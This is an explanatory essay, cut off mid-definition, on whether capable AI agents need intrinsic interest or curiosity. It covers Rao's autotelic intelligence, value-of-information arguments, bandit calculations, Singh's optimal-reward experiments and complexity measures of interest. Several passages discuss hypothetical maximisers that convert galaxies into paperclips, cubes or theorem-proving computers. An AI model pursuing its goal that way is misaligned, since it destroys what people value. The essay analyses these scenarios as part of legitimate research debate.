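# Can an AI need to find its own activity objectively interesting, and what would that require?

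## What the question asks

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. The designer usually supplies the goal, such as winning a game, answering a question correctly or cleaning a floor. Some writers think that a capable agent that only pursues a goal fixed in advance will eventually stagnate, and that a designer who wants it to keep going should build it to be motivated by how interesting its own activity is. The word "objectively" adds the requirement that the activity be interesting in fact, not merely by the agent's own rating.

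"Need", "interesting" and "stagnate" each have more than one meaning, and whether the claim is true may depend on which meanings are intended.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the technical terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the case of a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot is the agent. Its reward is a number it receives after each step, such as one point for every gram of dust, and its job is to collect as many points as it can over the long run. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it senses, such as "go back to the dock when the battery runs low". Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

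Any such learner has to balance exploration, which is trying options to learn what they yield, against exploitation, which is using the best option known so far. Someone who spends a month in a strange town and eats lunch out every day has the same problem. She may miss a better café if she settles on the first decent one, but if she tries a new place every day, she never gets to go back to her favourite. A sensible plan is to explore early and exploit late, because the earlier she finds a good café, the more often she can return to it.

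A goal is terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a shopper who wants chocolate. To get it he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he wants to get into the car, so he puts his keys in his pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, and he no longer has a reason to do any of these things. Curiosity can be tested the same way, by asking whether the agent would still investigate if it knew that nothing it found could help with anything else.

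An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own learning or experience, not from success at an assigned task. The vacuum cleaner would have one if it scored a point whenever its map of the flat improved, whether or not it picked up any dust. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the reward may depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about the environment. The idea comes partly from animal psychology. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites Harlow's 1950 observation that monkeys are eager to solve complex puzzles even when they get nothing for it.

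An intrinsic reward does not always involve interest, though. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on training language models, treats a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags as intrinsic, though it has nothing to do with interest in the ordinary sense. The paper also notes that intrinsic rewards are usually meant to speed up learning or exploration. Interest used this way serves some other goal of the designer's, whereas for an interest-driven agent, doing or learning something interesting is an end in itself.

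### Thinking for its own sake

The clearest published form of the proposal is Venkatesh Rao's essay *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017). It opens with a joke about a sprinter who runs fast because running hurts and he wants to get it over with. Rao thinks the joke is funny because nobody believes it, since great runners like to run. He calls their running "autotelic", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's word for an activity that is an end in itself, so it does not stop when it has achieved some outside purpose.

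Rao complains that most definitions of intelligence treat thinking as a means to an end. He distinguishes a "functional" intelligence, which thinks to get something, stops when it has it, and would skip the thinking if it could, from an "autotelic" intelligence, which thinks because it likes to. Rao would define intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, where "interesting" means roughly "enjoyable to think about". He admits that defining "interesting" this way is tautological.

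He illustrates the functional kind with the "sea sprout", a sea creature he takes from a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When young, it uses its brain to look for a good rock. Once it has anchored itself, it no longer needs the brain and eats it. A superintelligence whose problems could be solved once and for all might likewise discard its intelligence and end up as a kind of plant.

The animal is better known as the sea squirt, and the story is only half right, because the adult replaces its brain rather than living without one. According to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks*, a review of its nervous system, the larva does lose most of its neurons when it settles and changes form. But other cells of the larval nervous system then produce most of the neurons of a new one, and the adult still contracts its siphons and spawns in response to light.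 *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* (2026) studies this adult brain. Rao's argument mostly survives the correction, since an animal that loses what it used for swimming and grows what it needs for sitting still is still economizing on thinking.

In Rao's account, an autotelic mind's curiosity is an appetite rather than an objective, so it can be satisfied for a while but never for good. A functional mind looks for the information its current problem requires, whereas an autotelic mind lets its search for information lead its reasoning. Functional thinkers make their surroundings predictable because that saves thought, while autotelic thinkers fill theirs with mystery. A functional intelligence fails by losing, or in the extreme case by dying, and an autotelic one fails by becoming bored.

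Rao accepts that enjoying thought has a use. Evolution probably favoured curious monkeys because their discoveries benefited their relatives in the troop. But he compares thinking to sex and eating, which animals do for pleasure, serving the function without aiming at it. In the terms above, curiosity can be terminal for the monkey even though it evolved because it was useful.

The essay contains no experiment or algorithm, and its central contrast has a weakness. The functional mind stops thinking because its goals, such as finding a rock, can be finished. Making "as many paperclips as possible", the stock example of an alien goal in writing about AI, can't be finished, because there is always another paperclip to make and perhaps a better way to make it. Rao treats it as a goal that can be finished when he imagines machines that have "collected all the paperclips". His argument that the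 functional mind stops thinking therefore applies only to fixed goals that can be finished.

### What "need" can mean

Someone who says that a capable AI needs to find its own activity interesting may mean that it will perform worse without interest. Rao makes a claim of this sort when he says that a mediocre mind with interesting thoughts will probably get more thinking done than a brilliant mind doing chores. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the best-known objection, that an agent can replace curiosity with a calculation of how useful new information would be.

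She may instead be describing how the engineers made the machine. If they built it not to act without interest, it needs interest the way some cars need the driver to fasten the seat belt before they will start, even though the engine could run without the belt. Anyone can create a need like this by design, and its existence is not evidence that the design is good.

Or she may mean that the agent fares badly without interest. A dog shut up alone all day with food and water has what it needs to survive, but most owners would say it needs more. Rao uses this sense when he writes that a long life without interest is a curse for an autotelic intelligence. To apply it to a machine, we have to know what faring well or badly would mean for a machine, and we may not be able to learn that just by watching what it does. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left AI agents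 alone in a simulated world to see whether they would play. They offer behavioural criteria for play and leave open whether the agents experience anything like fun.

An argument for one of these needs doesn't carry over to the others. If the important jobs are dull, an agent that refuses to act without interest might perform worse because of this. Another agent might perform superbly without interest and still fare badly, if it has any welfare at all. Rao's essay uses all three senses without marking when it switches between them. Much of its persuasive force comes from the human case, where performance, motivation and welfare tend to go together, but nobody has shown that they do in machines.

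### What "stagnation" can mean

The charge that fixed goals lead to stagnation can also mean three things. It can mean that the agent does the same thing forever, that it stops learning when it could still improve, or that it makes a uniform world, whatever goes on inside the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that has the first and the last without the middle one. Their imaginary superintelligence wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years, and one galaxy, trying every plausible kind once, until the gains from a slightly better cheesecake had become negligible. Then it would turn the remaining galaxies into the winning recipe and eat that until the end of time. A human would find this unbearably dull. But the machine has already investigated every technology that had any chance of helping, so it has not neglected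 anything it had a reason to learn.

The experiment by Cloos and colleagues supplies a real example of the opposite case, in which an agent produced plenty of variety but failed to pick up a skill within its reach. In twenty-five consecutive hourly sessions, one of their thirteen agents laid out figures on the ground with blocks, such as a butterfly, an hourglass, and a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor, deliberately choosing shapes that were missing from its list of earlier ones. Yet it never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that the twelve others all wrote down, and it never stepped onto a raised platform in thirty hours, although nothing in the simulation prevented it.

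A monotonous outcome can arise without either of the other faults. An agent trying to fill the universe with titanium cubes could keep inventing cleverer ways to make them for a very long time while still producing only cubes. Finding its activity interesting would not obviously prevent this. Rao suggests that mathematics might be an inexhaustible source of interest, but a machine that found it endlessly interesting could convert everything within reach into identical computers for proving theorems.

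### Three designs

With a fixed reward, the designer sets the score once, and everything the agent does, including exploration, serves that score. One example is a language model rewarded for correct answers. The agent's behaviour can still be interesting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself in order to win. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) counts it as open-ended, meaning that it kept producing things both new to human observers and learnable by them. The paper adds that AlphaGo could do this only within Go.

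When the goal is interest, the designer assigns no task. The designer can instead compute an intrinsic reward and let the agent learn to maximise it. Cloos and colleagues used a different method. They connected a commercial coding assistant to a body on a simulated island and gave it a memory made of text files, one of which described it as curious and easily bored. Whenever it stopped, the software prompted it to continue. In the main experiment, which used the model Claude Opus 4.7, the agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, invented a form of bowling and tested how objects fly when thrown. Some also spent stretches doing nothing, answering each prompt with a single dot. The agents received no reward during these hours, so the runs are evidence about what a capable model does under such a description, but much weaker evidence that interest moved it. Reinforcement learning researchers use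 Rao's word "autotelic" in their own sense. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for an agent that generates its own goals and learning signals, whether or not it likes anything.

Open-ended learning with a stream of new tasks gets its variety from the environment. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) distinguishes this kind of open-endedness from the kind that belongs to the agent. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, where the training system prioritized the tasks from which the agent stood to learn most. The agent doesn't need a preference for novelty, because the training system keeps giving it new tasks. But this makes the design depend heavily on the supply of tasks. AdA's novelty began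 to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

### The decisions to take

Anyone building or judging an interest-driven agent has to make a series of decisions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Does the agent need interest at all, and in which sense of "need"? If a calculation of the value of information performs just as well, the case for interest has to rest on something other than performance.
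2. What counts as objectively interesting? Rao's definition will not do for this purpose, since what is enjoyable to think about depends on who is thinking.
3. How does interest become a number that an agent can learn from? Rao names the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose theory is an answer to this question, as the only prominent researcher he knows of who was thinking along such lines.
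4. What stops the agent from raising the number without doing anything interesting?
5. Where does the supply of interesting things come from? Rao doubts that a mind can manufacture novelty for itself, with mathematics as a possible exception.
6. Should interest be the only goal, or should it share the agent with a fixed reward, and in what proportion?
7. How would one test whether the agent keeps going, and whether interest is the reason?
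8. Would the agent be safe for people? Rao looks forward to autotelic superintelligences as partners in exploring the universe. That they would find the universe interesting is part of their definition. That they would find people interesting, or treat well whatever interested them, is not.

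## Deciding whether a capable agent needs interest at all

A designer who makes an agent care whether its activity is interesting gives it a goal besides her own, and it will spend some of its time on that goal. She has a better reason to accept this if the agent would perform worse without the added goal, which depends on how well an agent with only a fixed reward can decide what is worth finding out.

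### Why a fixed reward might not be enough

Researchers usually build agents to maximise expected reward, which is the average of an action's possible rewards, weighted by their probability. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. On this view, a capable agent would become curious wherever curiosity increased its reward, and designers wouldn't have to add curiosity separately.

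The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, calls the maximisation of expected reward "closed-ended". An agent that does this reduces the evidence for and against an action to a single number. Goertzel wants it to keep both the scenarios in which the action goes well and those in which it goes badly, because it may have something to learn from each. After more thought, it might redefine the action or decide that it had been treating different kinds of reward as one. He accepts calculating expected rewards as one tool among others, but objects to designers building the reward in so deeply that the agent can never revise it.

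Goertzel would put two goals from Weaver's PhD thesis *Open Ended Intelligence* at the top. "Individuation" means surviving as a distinct individual, and "self-transcendence" means growing into something that the present self could not understand. The goals conflict, as Goertzel acknowledges, because a system that changes radically may not survive as the same system. An agent with these goals would not want to cover the universe with paperclips, because it would destroy itself by doing so.

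Goertzel accepts that somebody might build a paperclip maximiser anyway, but he would class it with atom bombs rather than general intelligences. That classification doesn't establish whether the machine would stop learning or lose to a rival with open-ended goals. He predicts that open-ended systems would have an evolutionary advantage in uncertain times, but he gives no evidence for this and admits that he has not properly justified several of his conclusions. Self-transcendence also differs from interest, because an agent could transform itself repeatedly out of a sense of duty.

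Tim Tyler, a critic of Yudkowsky's, defends a more modest kind of need. He argues that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning that it is useful to almost any agent, whatever its goal. An agent that searches a large unexplored space efficiently avoids returning to places it has already sampled, just as someone looking for lost keys avoids rechecking the same drawer. From the outside, this looks like boredom. Tyler's claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the agent feels bored.

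### Curiosity by calculation

Tyler was replying to Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Yudkowsky thinks people value novelty, or at least a certain kind that he defines, for its own sake. Like Rao, he thinks evolution favoured this preference because exploring was useful. He warns readers not to conclude that every rational agent must share it. Every agent has to balance exploration against exploitation, but human boredom is only one way to do that, and not the most efficient.

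Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximiser that would begin by putting many resources into searching for better ways to make paperclips and harvest material from stars. As the search turned up less and less, it would think less and manufacture more. At every stage it would use the best method it knew, over and over. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens without our taste for novelty who spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have found, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better one.

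Some of his readers doubted that humans care about novelty as much as he does. One pointed out that plenty of people are happy to win the same way every year as long as they keep getting money and status. Another mentioned people who can play Mario Kart thousands of times and enjoy it. If these readers are right, good performance doesn't depend much on a desire for novelty, even in humans.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more fully that the case for curiosity rests on a false choice between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything. An agent can instead estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do at its goal because of what it would learn. It can then investigate whenever that benefit outweighs the time and resources needed, without having to enjoy investigating.

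The difficulty is that nobody can estimate the value of a discovery they don't foresee. A curious person might dig up an oddly coloured patch of ground for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that our sense of which odd things deserve a look comes from past cases in which looking proved useful. A machine could study those cases and form a general idea of what information turns out to be useful for unexpected reasons. It could then adopt a policy, such as always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom but digging up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results came in. It might well do better than we do, because what interests people isn't always what is useful. People were satisfied for a long time with the theory that Thor's anger caused lightning, while students today are often bored by the physics, which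 is far more useful.

This is persuasive for a superintelligence, the kind of mind they have in view. For a less capable machine, the estimate may be very hard to make. In the textbook calculation, the agent considers every answer it might get and works out what each would be worth, which depends on everything it might do later. An agent with limited computing power has to cut this calculation short, and it may then undervalue discoveries whose benefits come late.

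Their cheesecake eater is an example of the calculation working. It tries new recipes for a million years and then repeats the best one for ever. The machine can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to make and eat the plausible candidates, though it can skip sugar cubes, which are clearly not cheesecake. The search uses up only one galaxy in a billion, so a recipe slightly more than a billionth tastier would make the search worthwhile. This assumes that the machine's tastes stay the same and that it doesn't mind repetition. If a recipe became less tasty each time the machine ate it, the best plan would involve rotating between recipes.

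Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a machine would not give itself curiosity just because it understood how pleasant curiosity is. They first imagine a machine that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and could rebuild itself to pursue happiness. It would correctly predict that its new self would be happy and would not want to change back. It would also predict that the new self would spend resources on being happy that could have gone into cubes. Because it judges the change by the number of cubes, it would decline. A person offered a pill that made her care only about titanium cubes would decline for the same sort of reason, even though she would be very glad afterwards to have taken it.

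They then apply the reasoning to curiosity. For a machine that investigates things only for what it can use, a drug that made investigation delightful would be like a drug that made a person delight in opening car doors on a shopping trip. It would not help her shop, and she might keep opening and closing the door instead of going to the shops.

The argument assumes that the machine already accounts properly for the value of information, a condition that Yudkowsky and Soares mention only briefly. A cube maximiser that doesn't might keep missing better ways to make cubes because it can't see far enough ahead to know that they are worth looking for. A drive to investigate might then lead to more cubes, and the maximiser's own goal would give it reason to accept that drive. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that language models may mix instrumental strategies into their final goals, as humans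 did, and that an AI whose early training rewarded random exploration might develop drives of its own. They don't expect such drives to look much like human curiosity, and they think an agent that could replace them with a better calculation might well do so.

### Two machines

Suppose an agent can pull one of two slot machines each turn. The first always pays 1. The second has never been tried, and the agent thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it always pays 2 and a 0.8 probability that it never pays. One pull of the second machine will show which is true.

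If the agent averages these possibilities immediately, the untried machine is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 a pull, which is less than 1, so the agent never tries it. This is the kind of premature averaging that Goertzel complains about, but an agent can maximise expected reward without doing it. An agent that plans ahead keeps the two possibilities separate, because it would stay with the new machine if it paid and go back to the old one if it didn't.

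The agent loses 0.6 on average on its first pull of the untried machine, because it gives up a certain 1 for an expected 0.4. In return, it has a 0.2 chance of getting 1 more than before on every later turn. With N turns left, including this one, the expected gain is 0.2 × (N − 1), which is more than 0.6 only if N is more than 4.

| Turns left | Expected total if the agent keeps to the known machine | Expected total if it tries the other first |
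|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 119.2 |

If the experiment is worth doing, the agent should do it immediately. With ten turns left, trying the new machine now brings 11.2 on average, but waiting one turn brings only 11, because it leaves one fewer turn to use a good result. After the pull, the agent has nothing left to learn, so it pulls the better machine until its turns run out. Yudkowsky wonders in *In Praise of Boredom* whether people become more tolerant of repetition as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

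If the turns never end, the agent needs some way to compare endless streams of reward. The usual way is a discount factor, a number d between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for every turn it has to wait. The later turns then have a combined weight of d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Trying the new machine is worthwhile only if 0.2 × d/(1 − d) is more than 0.6, so an agent patient enough to have a d above 0.75 tries it once, and a less patient agent never does.

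At a discount factor of 0.7, keeping to the known machine is worth about 3.33 and trying the other is worth 3.2, so the agent doesn't try it. A one-off bonus for doing something interesting would change that if it were above about 0.13. If the 0.7 reflects what the agent's designer wants, such a bonus leaves her worse off by about 0.13 in expectation. But if she plans to run the agent for a hundred turns and cares equally about all of them, the 0.7 is a fault in how the agent plans, and the same bonus raises her expected total from 100 to 119.2.

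An agent can make this sort of comparison among many machines at once. In *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, Banks and Sundaram (1994) describe a theorem of Gittins and Jones as perhaps the most powerful single result on such problems. It shows that the agent can score each machine separately and work out the best strategy from the scores, provided that the machines are independent of each other and the agent discounts an endless future at a constant rate. The score of the untried machine is the steady payment that the agent would find exactly as attractive as a chance to try it, which in this example is 0.4/(1 − 0.8d). At a discount factor of 0.9, the score is about 1.43, although the machine pays only 0.4 on average. The extra 1.03 is the value the agent places on the machine's novelty, and it is gone after one pull. The agent tries new machines because it has calculated what they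 are worth, not because it likes them, though an observer might say that it does.

Tyler and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a good optimiser explores, but they disagree about how long it keeps exploring. Tyler says the paperclip maximiser stops only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which it runs out of things to find, and that merely learning how best to spread through a galaxy would require experiments on a vast scale. Yudkowsky replied that there is a best balance between exploring and exploiting, and that it leads to a future humans would consider boring and worthless. Mathematics may support Tyler's view, since no general method can solve all its problems, and some of the unsolved ones might matter even to a paperclip maximiser. Chess supports Yudkowsky's view, because in endings that computers have completely solved, the variety of plans and styles that makes the game interesting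 is replaced by a list of correct moves. But a chessboard has far fewer possibilities than the universe, and nobody knows how soon the universe's useful discoveries would run out.

### When the best policy never finds out

An agent can do the calculation perfectly and still choose the worse option forever. With a discount factor of 0.7, it never tries the second machine, even though that machine would have paid double in one case out of five.

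The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that this can happen even to agents that do experiment. He studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that such a problem is often equivalent to a two-armed bandit, the economists' name for a choice between two slot machines. Rothschild found that, in general, a seller who follows the best possible policy and has a limited list of prices to choose from is not certain to eventually learn the truth about demand.

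Suppose a shopkeeper knows how well her umbrellas sell at £5 and tries £7 for a while. The higher price is in fact better, but the first dozen customers happen to leave without buying. Her estimate of sales at £7 falls until another day's trial would probably lose her more money than the information is worth. She goes back to £5, where she learns nothing more about sales at £7, so she never corrects a mistake that came from bad luck rather than bad reasoning.

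Customers can make matters worse by refusing a price in order to get a lower one later. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* analyses such a market and finds that the seller often does best to charge prices from which she learns nothing useful.

Rothschild's result gives those who think an agent needs interest a real example of learning that stops too soon, and more computing power wouldn't fix it. Curiosity would lead some of the unlucky shopkeepers to better prices. It would also make others keep testing prices that really are bad. Because the seller's policy was already the best available by her own measure, the losses would on average outweigh the gains. Interest is worth adding only if someone wants the knowledge for a reason that the seller's score leaves out. The other shops in the street might, for example, because they could copy her prices without paying for the experiments.

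### Agents that plan badly

The best evidence that interest can improve performance comes from a group at the University of Michigan and the University of Massachusetts. Singh, who is also one of the authors of *Reward is enough*, led the early work. The group separated the designer's score from the reward that the agent learns from. They called the score "fitness", by analogy with evolution, and asked which reward would lead a given agent to the highest fitness. In symbols, the best reward is

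r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the agent's whole life when it learns from reward r, F is the designer's score for that life, and E is the average over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The designer's own score is always among the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than it. The experiments are informative about how much better another reward can do and what it consists of.

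Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a simulated animal in a grid of thirty-six squares with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. The group tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best food-only reward also penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the animal kept drinking instead of eating.

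In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The animal had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions. In one version the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward function still encouraged it to open boxes. A hungry animal received −0.01 on the step when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The animal therefore opened boxes before there was any food, and it could eat at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. An animal whose reward depended only on eating had to learn about boxes after the food arrived.

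*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, includes a starker case. A simulated bird hunts for worms in three short dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see the new worm until it is standing on it. The bird also plans with a faulty model of its world, in which only what it senses now matters. So it can't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty, and it expects food where it has found food before.

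A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.086 worms on average in 10,000 steps, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.51, and one with the best reward that the researchers found ate 408.70. This reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done lately in the same place. For the second part, the bird received 0 for repeating an action it had taken there one step before, half the possible amount after two steps, and nine tenths after ten. This crude sort of interest kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors. Unlike the preference for novelty in the two-machine example, it never wore off, which helped here because the worms kept moving.

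Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then asked whether such a reward helps because of what the world is like or because of what the agent can't do. First they let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. It sometimes needed to look eight steps ahead to reach a worm. At a depth of eight or more, the eating reward alone was optimal. At a depth of zero, the bird acted randomly under any reward. At depths in between, the recency reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

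They also compared the bird that can't see the worm with one that remembers which corridors it has checked. These runs lasted 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best mixture of eating and recency | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The mixture made up for much of the bird's poor memory, but a bird with a proper memory and no reward for novelty still did better. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from its designer's. A separate reward becomes less useful as agents become less limited.

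So a limited agent may need a different reward, but not necessarily a reward for interest. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird did better when it was penalized for going where its predictions were failing. They put a dark room in the middle of its world, covering two squares that the bird could not tell apart. With a reward only for eating, the bird kept going in and coming out on the same side, each time expecting that it might come out on the other. The best reward they found gave 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for unfamiliar actions, and −0.963 for going where its predictions were failing. With this reward, the bird took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138. The best possible result for a bird that avoids the room was 0.0903. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) likens the penalty to anxiety.

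In another test, a jointed arm had to swing its tip above a line. The most useful addition to the reward was the tip's height, which has nothing to do with interest.

Chess shows how these results bear on the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares. They compare a superintelligence that adopts curiosity to a grandmaster who becomes sentimental about his pawns and presumably plays worse. Sorg describes a designer whose chess program learns too little from wins and losses because they come only at the end of the game. Rewarding the program for taking the opponent's queen might help, even though the designer doesn't care about queens. Both can be right, because the grandmaster already knows when a pawn is worth protecting and the weak program still has to learn what a queen is worth.

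The experiments also have limits. The worlds are tiny, and the researchers found the rewards by simulating many lives in the same kind of world in which they then measured them. A designer can't do that with a household robot. Some evidence suggests that the results don't depend on fine tuning. The best rewards for the dark room also worked well in a world with a giant fan blowing the bird off course, and so did a version with rounded weights. The recency reward is also related to the exploration bonuses that designers add to much larger systems. But these experiments can't show whether a capable modern agent is more like the bird that remembers or the bird that waits in an empty corridor.

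### Which kind of stagnation interest would cure

These arguments support interest most strongly as a remedy for an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that can't see far enough ahead, or whose picture of the world is wrong, may stop improving when it still could, and a reward for novelty can start it learning again. No real agent can plan perfectly in a world much larger than itself, so this need will probably never disappear completely. But anything that compensates for the agent's particular weakness could meet the need. A designer who knows the weakness may do better to repair it, for instance by giving the agent a memory, and she may find that the agent needs caution instead. Rothschild's unlucky shopkeeper has no weakness to repair, so a designer would make her curious only if something besides her profits mattered.

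Tyler is right that an efficient agent avoids repetition while there is something useful left to find, and Yudkowsky is right that a fixed goal doesn't rule it out afterwards. An agent that repeats the best thing it knows isn't performing badly if further search wouldn't be worth the resources. A designer who objects to this repetition wants variety for its own sake, and she has to put that into the goal because the agent has no reason to add it.

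Goertzel mainly objects to the uniform world that a paperclip maximiser would make. Yudkowsky dislikes that world just as much, and disagrees only that a machine capable of making it would have to be stupid. Valuing interest only as a means to its goal would not stop a machine from making such a world. If the goal were to make titanium cubes, more curiosity would only help the machine fill the universe with them sooner.

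## Choosing what "objectively interesting" means

A designer who wants an agent to pursue interest for its own sake has to write interest into the agent's goal, so she has to define it. Rao defines "interesting" as "enjoyable to think about", which makes counting to a million over and over interesting if the agent enjoys it. An objective standard has to make it possible for the agent to be wrong about whether its activity is interesting.

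"Objectively interesting" has four main possible meanings. Interest could be a property of the activity itself, a fact about what a particular learner can get from it, a matter on which competent judges agree, or a kind of value. The same activity can be interesting in one sense but not in another, and some senses are much easier to measure than others.

### A property of the thing itself

Theorists who want to measure structure without mentioning an observer usually start with a string of 0s and 1s, because a computer can store a picture, a book or a genome as one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer U print x and stop:

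C(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because the shortest way to produce them is to list them. Complexity is therefore a poor measure of interest. It puts the coin tosses at the top, and most people would find them as dull as the zeros.

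The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, recommends looking at how long the computer has to run. He calls an object logically deep if it contains evidence of a long computation, or of a physical process that a computer would need a long time to simulate. A fossil is deep because only a long evolution could plausibly have produced it. The fragments of a smashed pane of glass also fit together in enormous detail, but they aren't deep because one blow of a hammer can produce that detail.

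Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simple version of the definition:

depth_c(x) = min{time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ C(x) + c}

Here time(p) is the number of steps p takes. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Without the limit on length, nothing would be deep, because a program that lists a string can print it quickly. The coin tosses are shallow because the program that lists them is about as short as the shortest one, so it is within the limit. The zeros are also shallow. The program that lists them is far too long, but the short loop prints them quickly too.

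The second million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them by computing pi and discarding the first million digits. This takes much longer than printing them from a list. The digits may therefore be deep, though Bennett says this is unproven because there could be a short program that is also fast.

Another advantage of depth is that it can't be produced quickly. According to Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process without randomness can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process with randomness can do so only with low probability. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) gives the example of a single bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient. Its descendants soon fill the flask, but nearly all the organized complexity was already present in the first bacterium. Similarly, an agent that wanted depth would gain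 almost nothing by copying a good book a thousand times.

The computer scientist Moshe Koppel proposed a different measure, called sophistication. It divides the description of a string into a program p, which contains the pattern, and data d, which fill in the details. In the version that Antunes and colleagues use,

soph_c(x) = min{|p| : U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c}

where p must also finish running whatever data it receives. Sophistication is the length of the shortest pattern that belongs to a nearly shortest description of the whole. For coin tosses, the pattern is "print the data", which is very short. For zeros, the whole description is short, so the pattern must be too.

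Antunes and colleagues replaced each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. They proved that depth and sophistication then differ only by small terms, as long as one allows slightly different values of c. Koppel had expected something similar. In a passage quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), he wrote that it was not difficult to translate the two into a common range. Depth counts steps of work and sophistication counts bits of pattern, so their agreement suggests that both measure something real about the string.

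Neither would be easy to use. Bennett points out that with exponential effort one can prove that a deep object is deep, but one can never prove that a shallow object is shallow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that sophistication has the reverse difficulty. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication is also unstable, since for infinitely many strings a small increase in c lowers it by at least three quarters of the string's length.

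An agent that sought depth might pursue odd things even if it could measure depth perfectly. Suppose a short program scrambles digits for a year, in a way that allows no shortcut, and then prints a million of them. The output is deep, but it would look like coin tosses to anyone who didn't know the program. The agent might still produce huge amounts of it.

### What a learner can still learn

On one view, how interesting something is depends on who is learning from it, but it is still objective because what a given learner would learn is a matter of fact. A Latin grammar is interesting to a beginner who can read it, but it offers little to a professor of Latin and nothing to someone who can't read. The beginner may give up on it after a page and be wrong to do so. Schmidhuber's theory builds on this idea by rewarding an agent for improvements in its ability to compress what it has observed.

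Finzi and colleagues have given a precise definition of how much structure there is for an observer with limited computing power. They call it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be the data, treated as random, and let P be a program that assigns a probability to every possible value of X within a time limit T. The best such program is

P\* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once one has the program, and it is large when the data keep surprising the program. The two terms of the best program have separate names:

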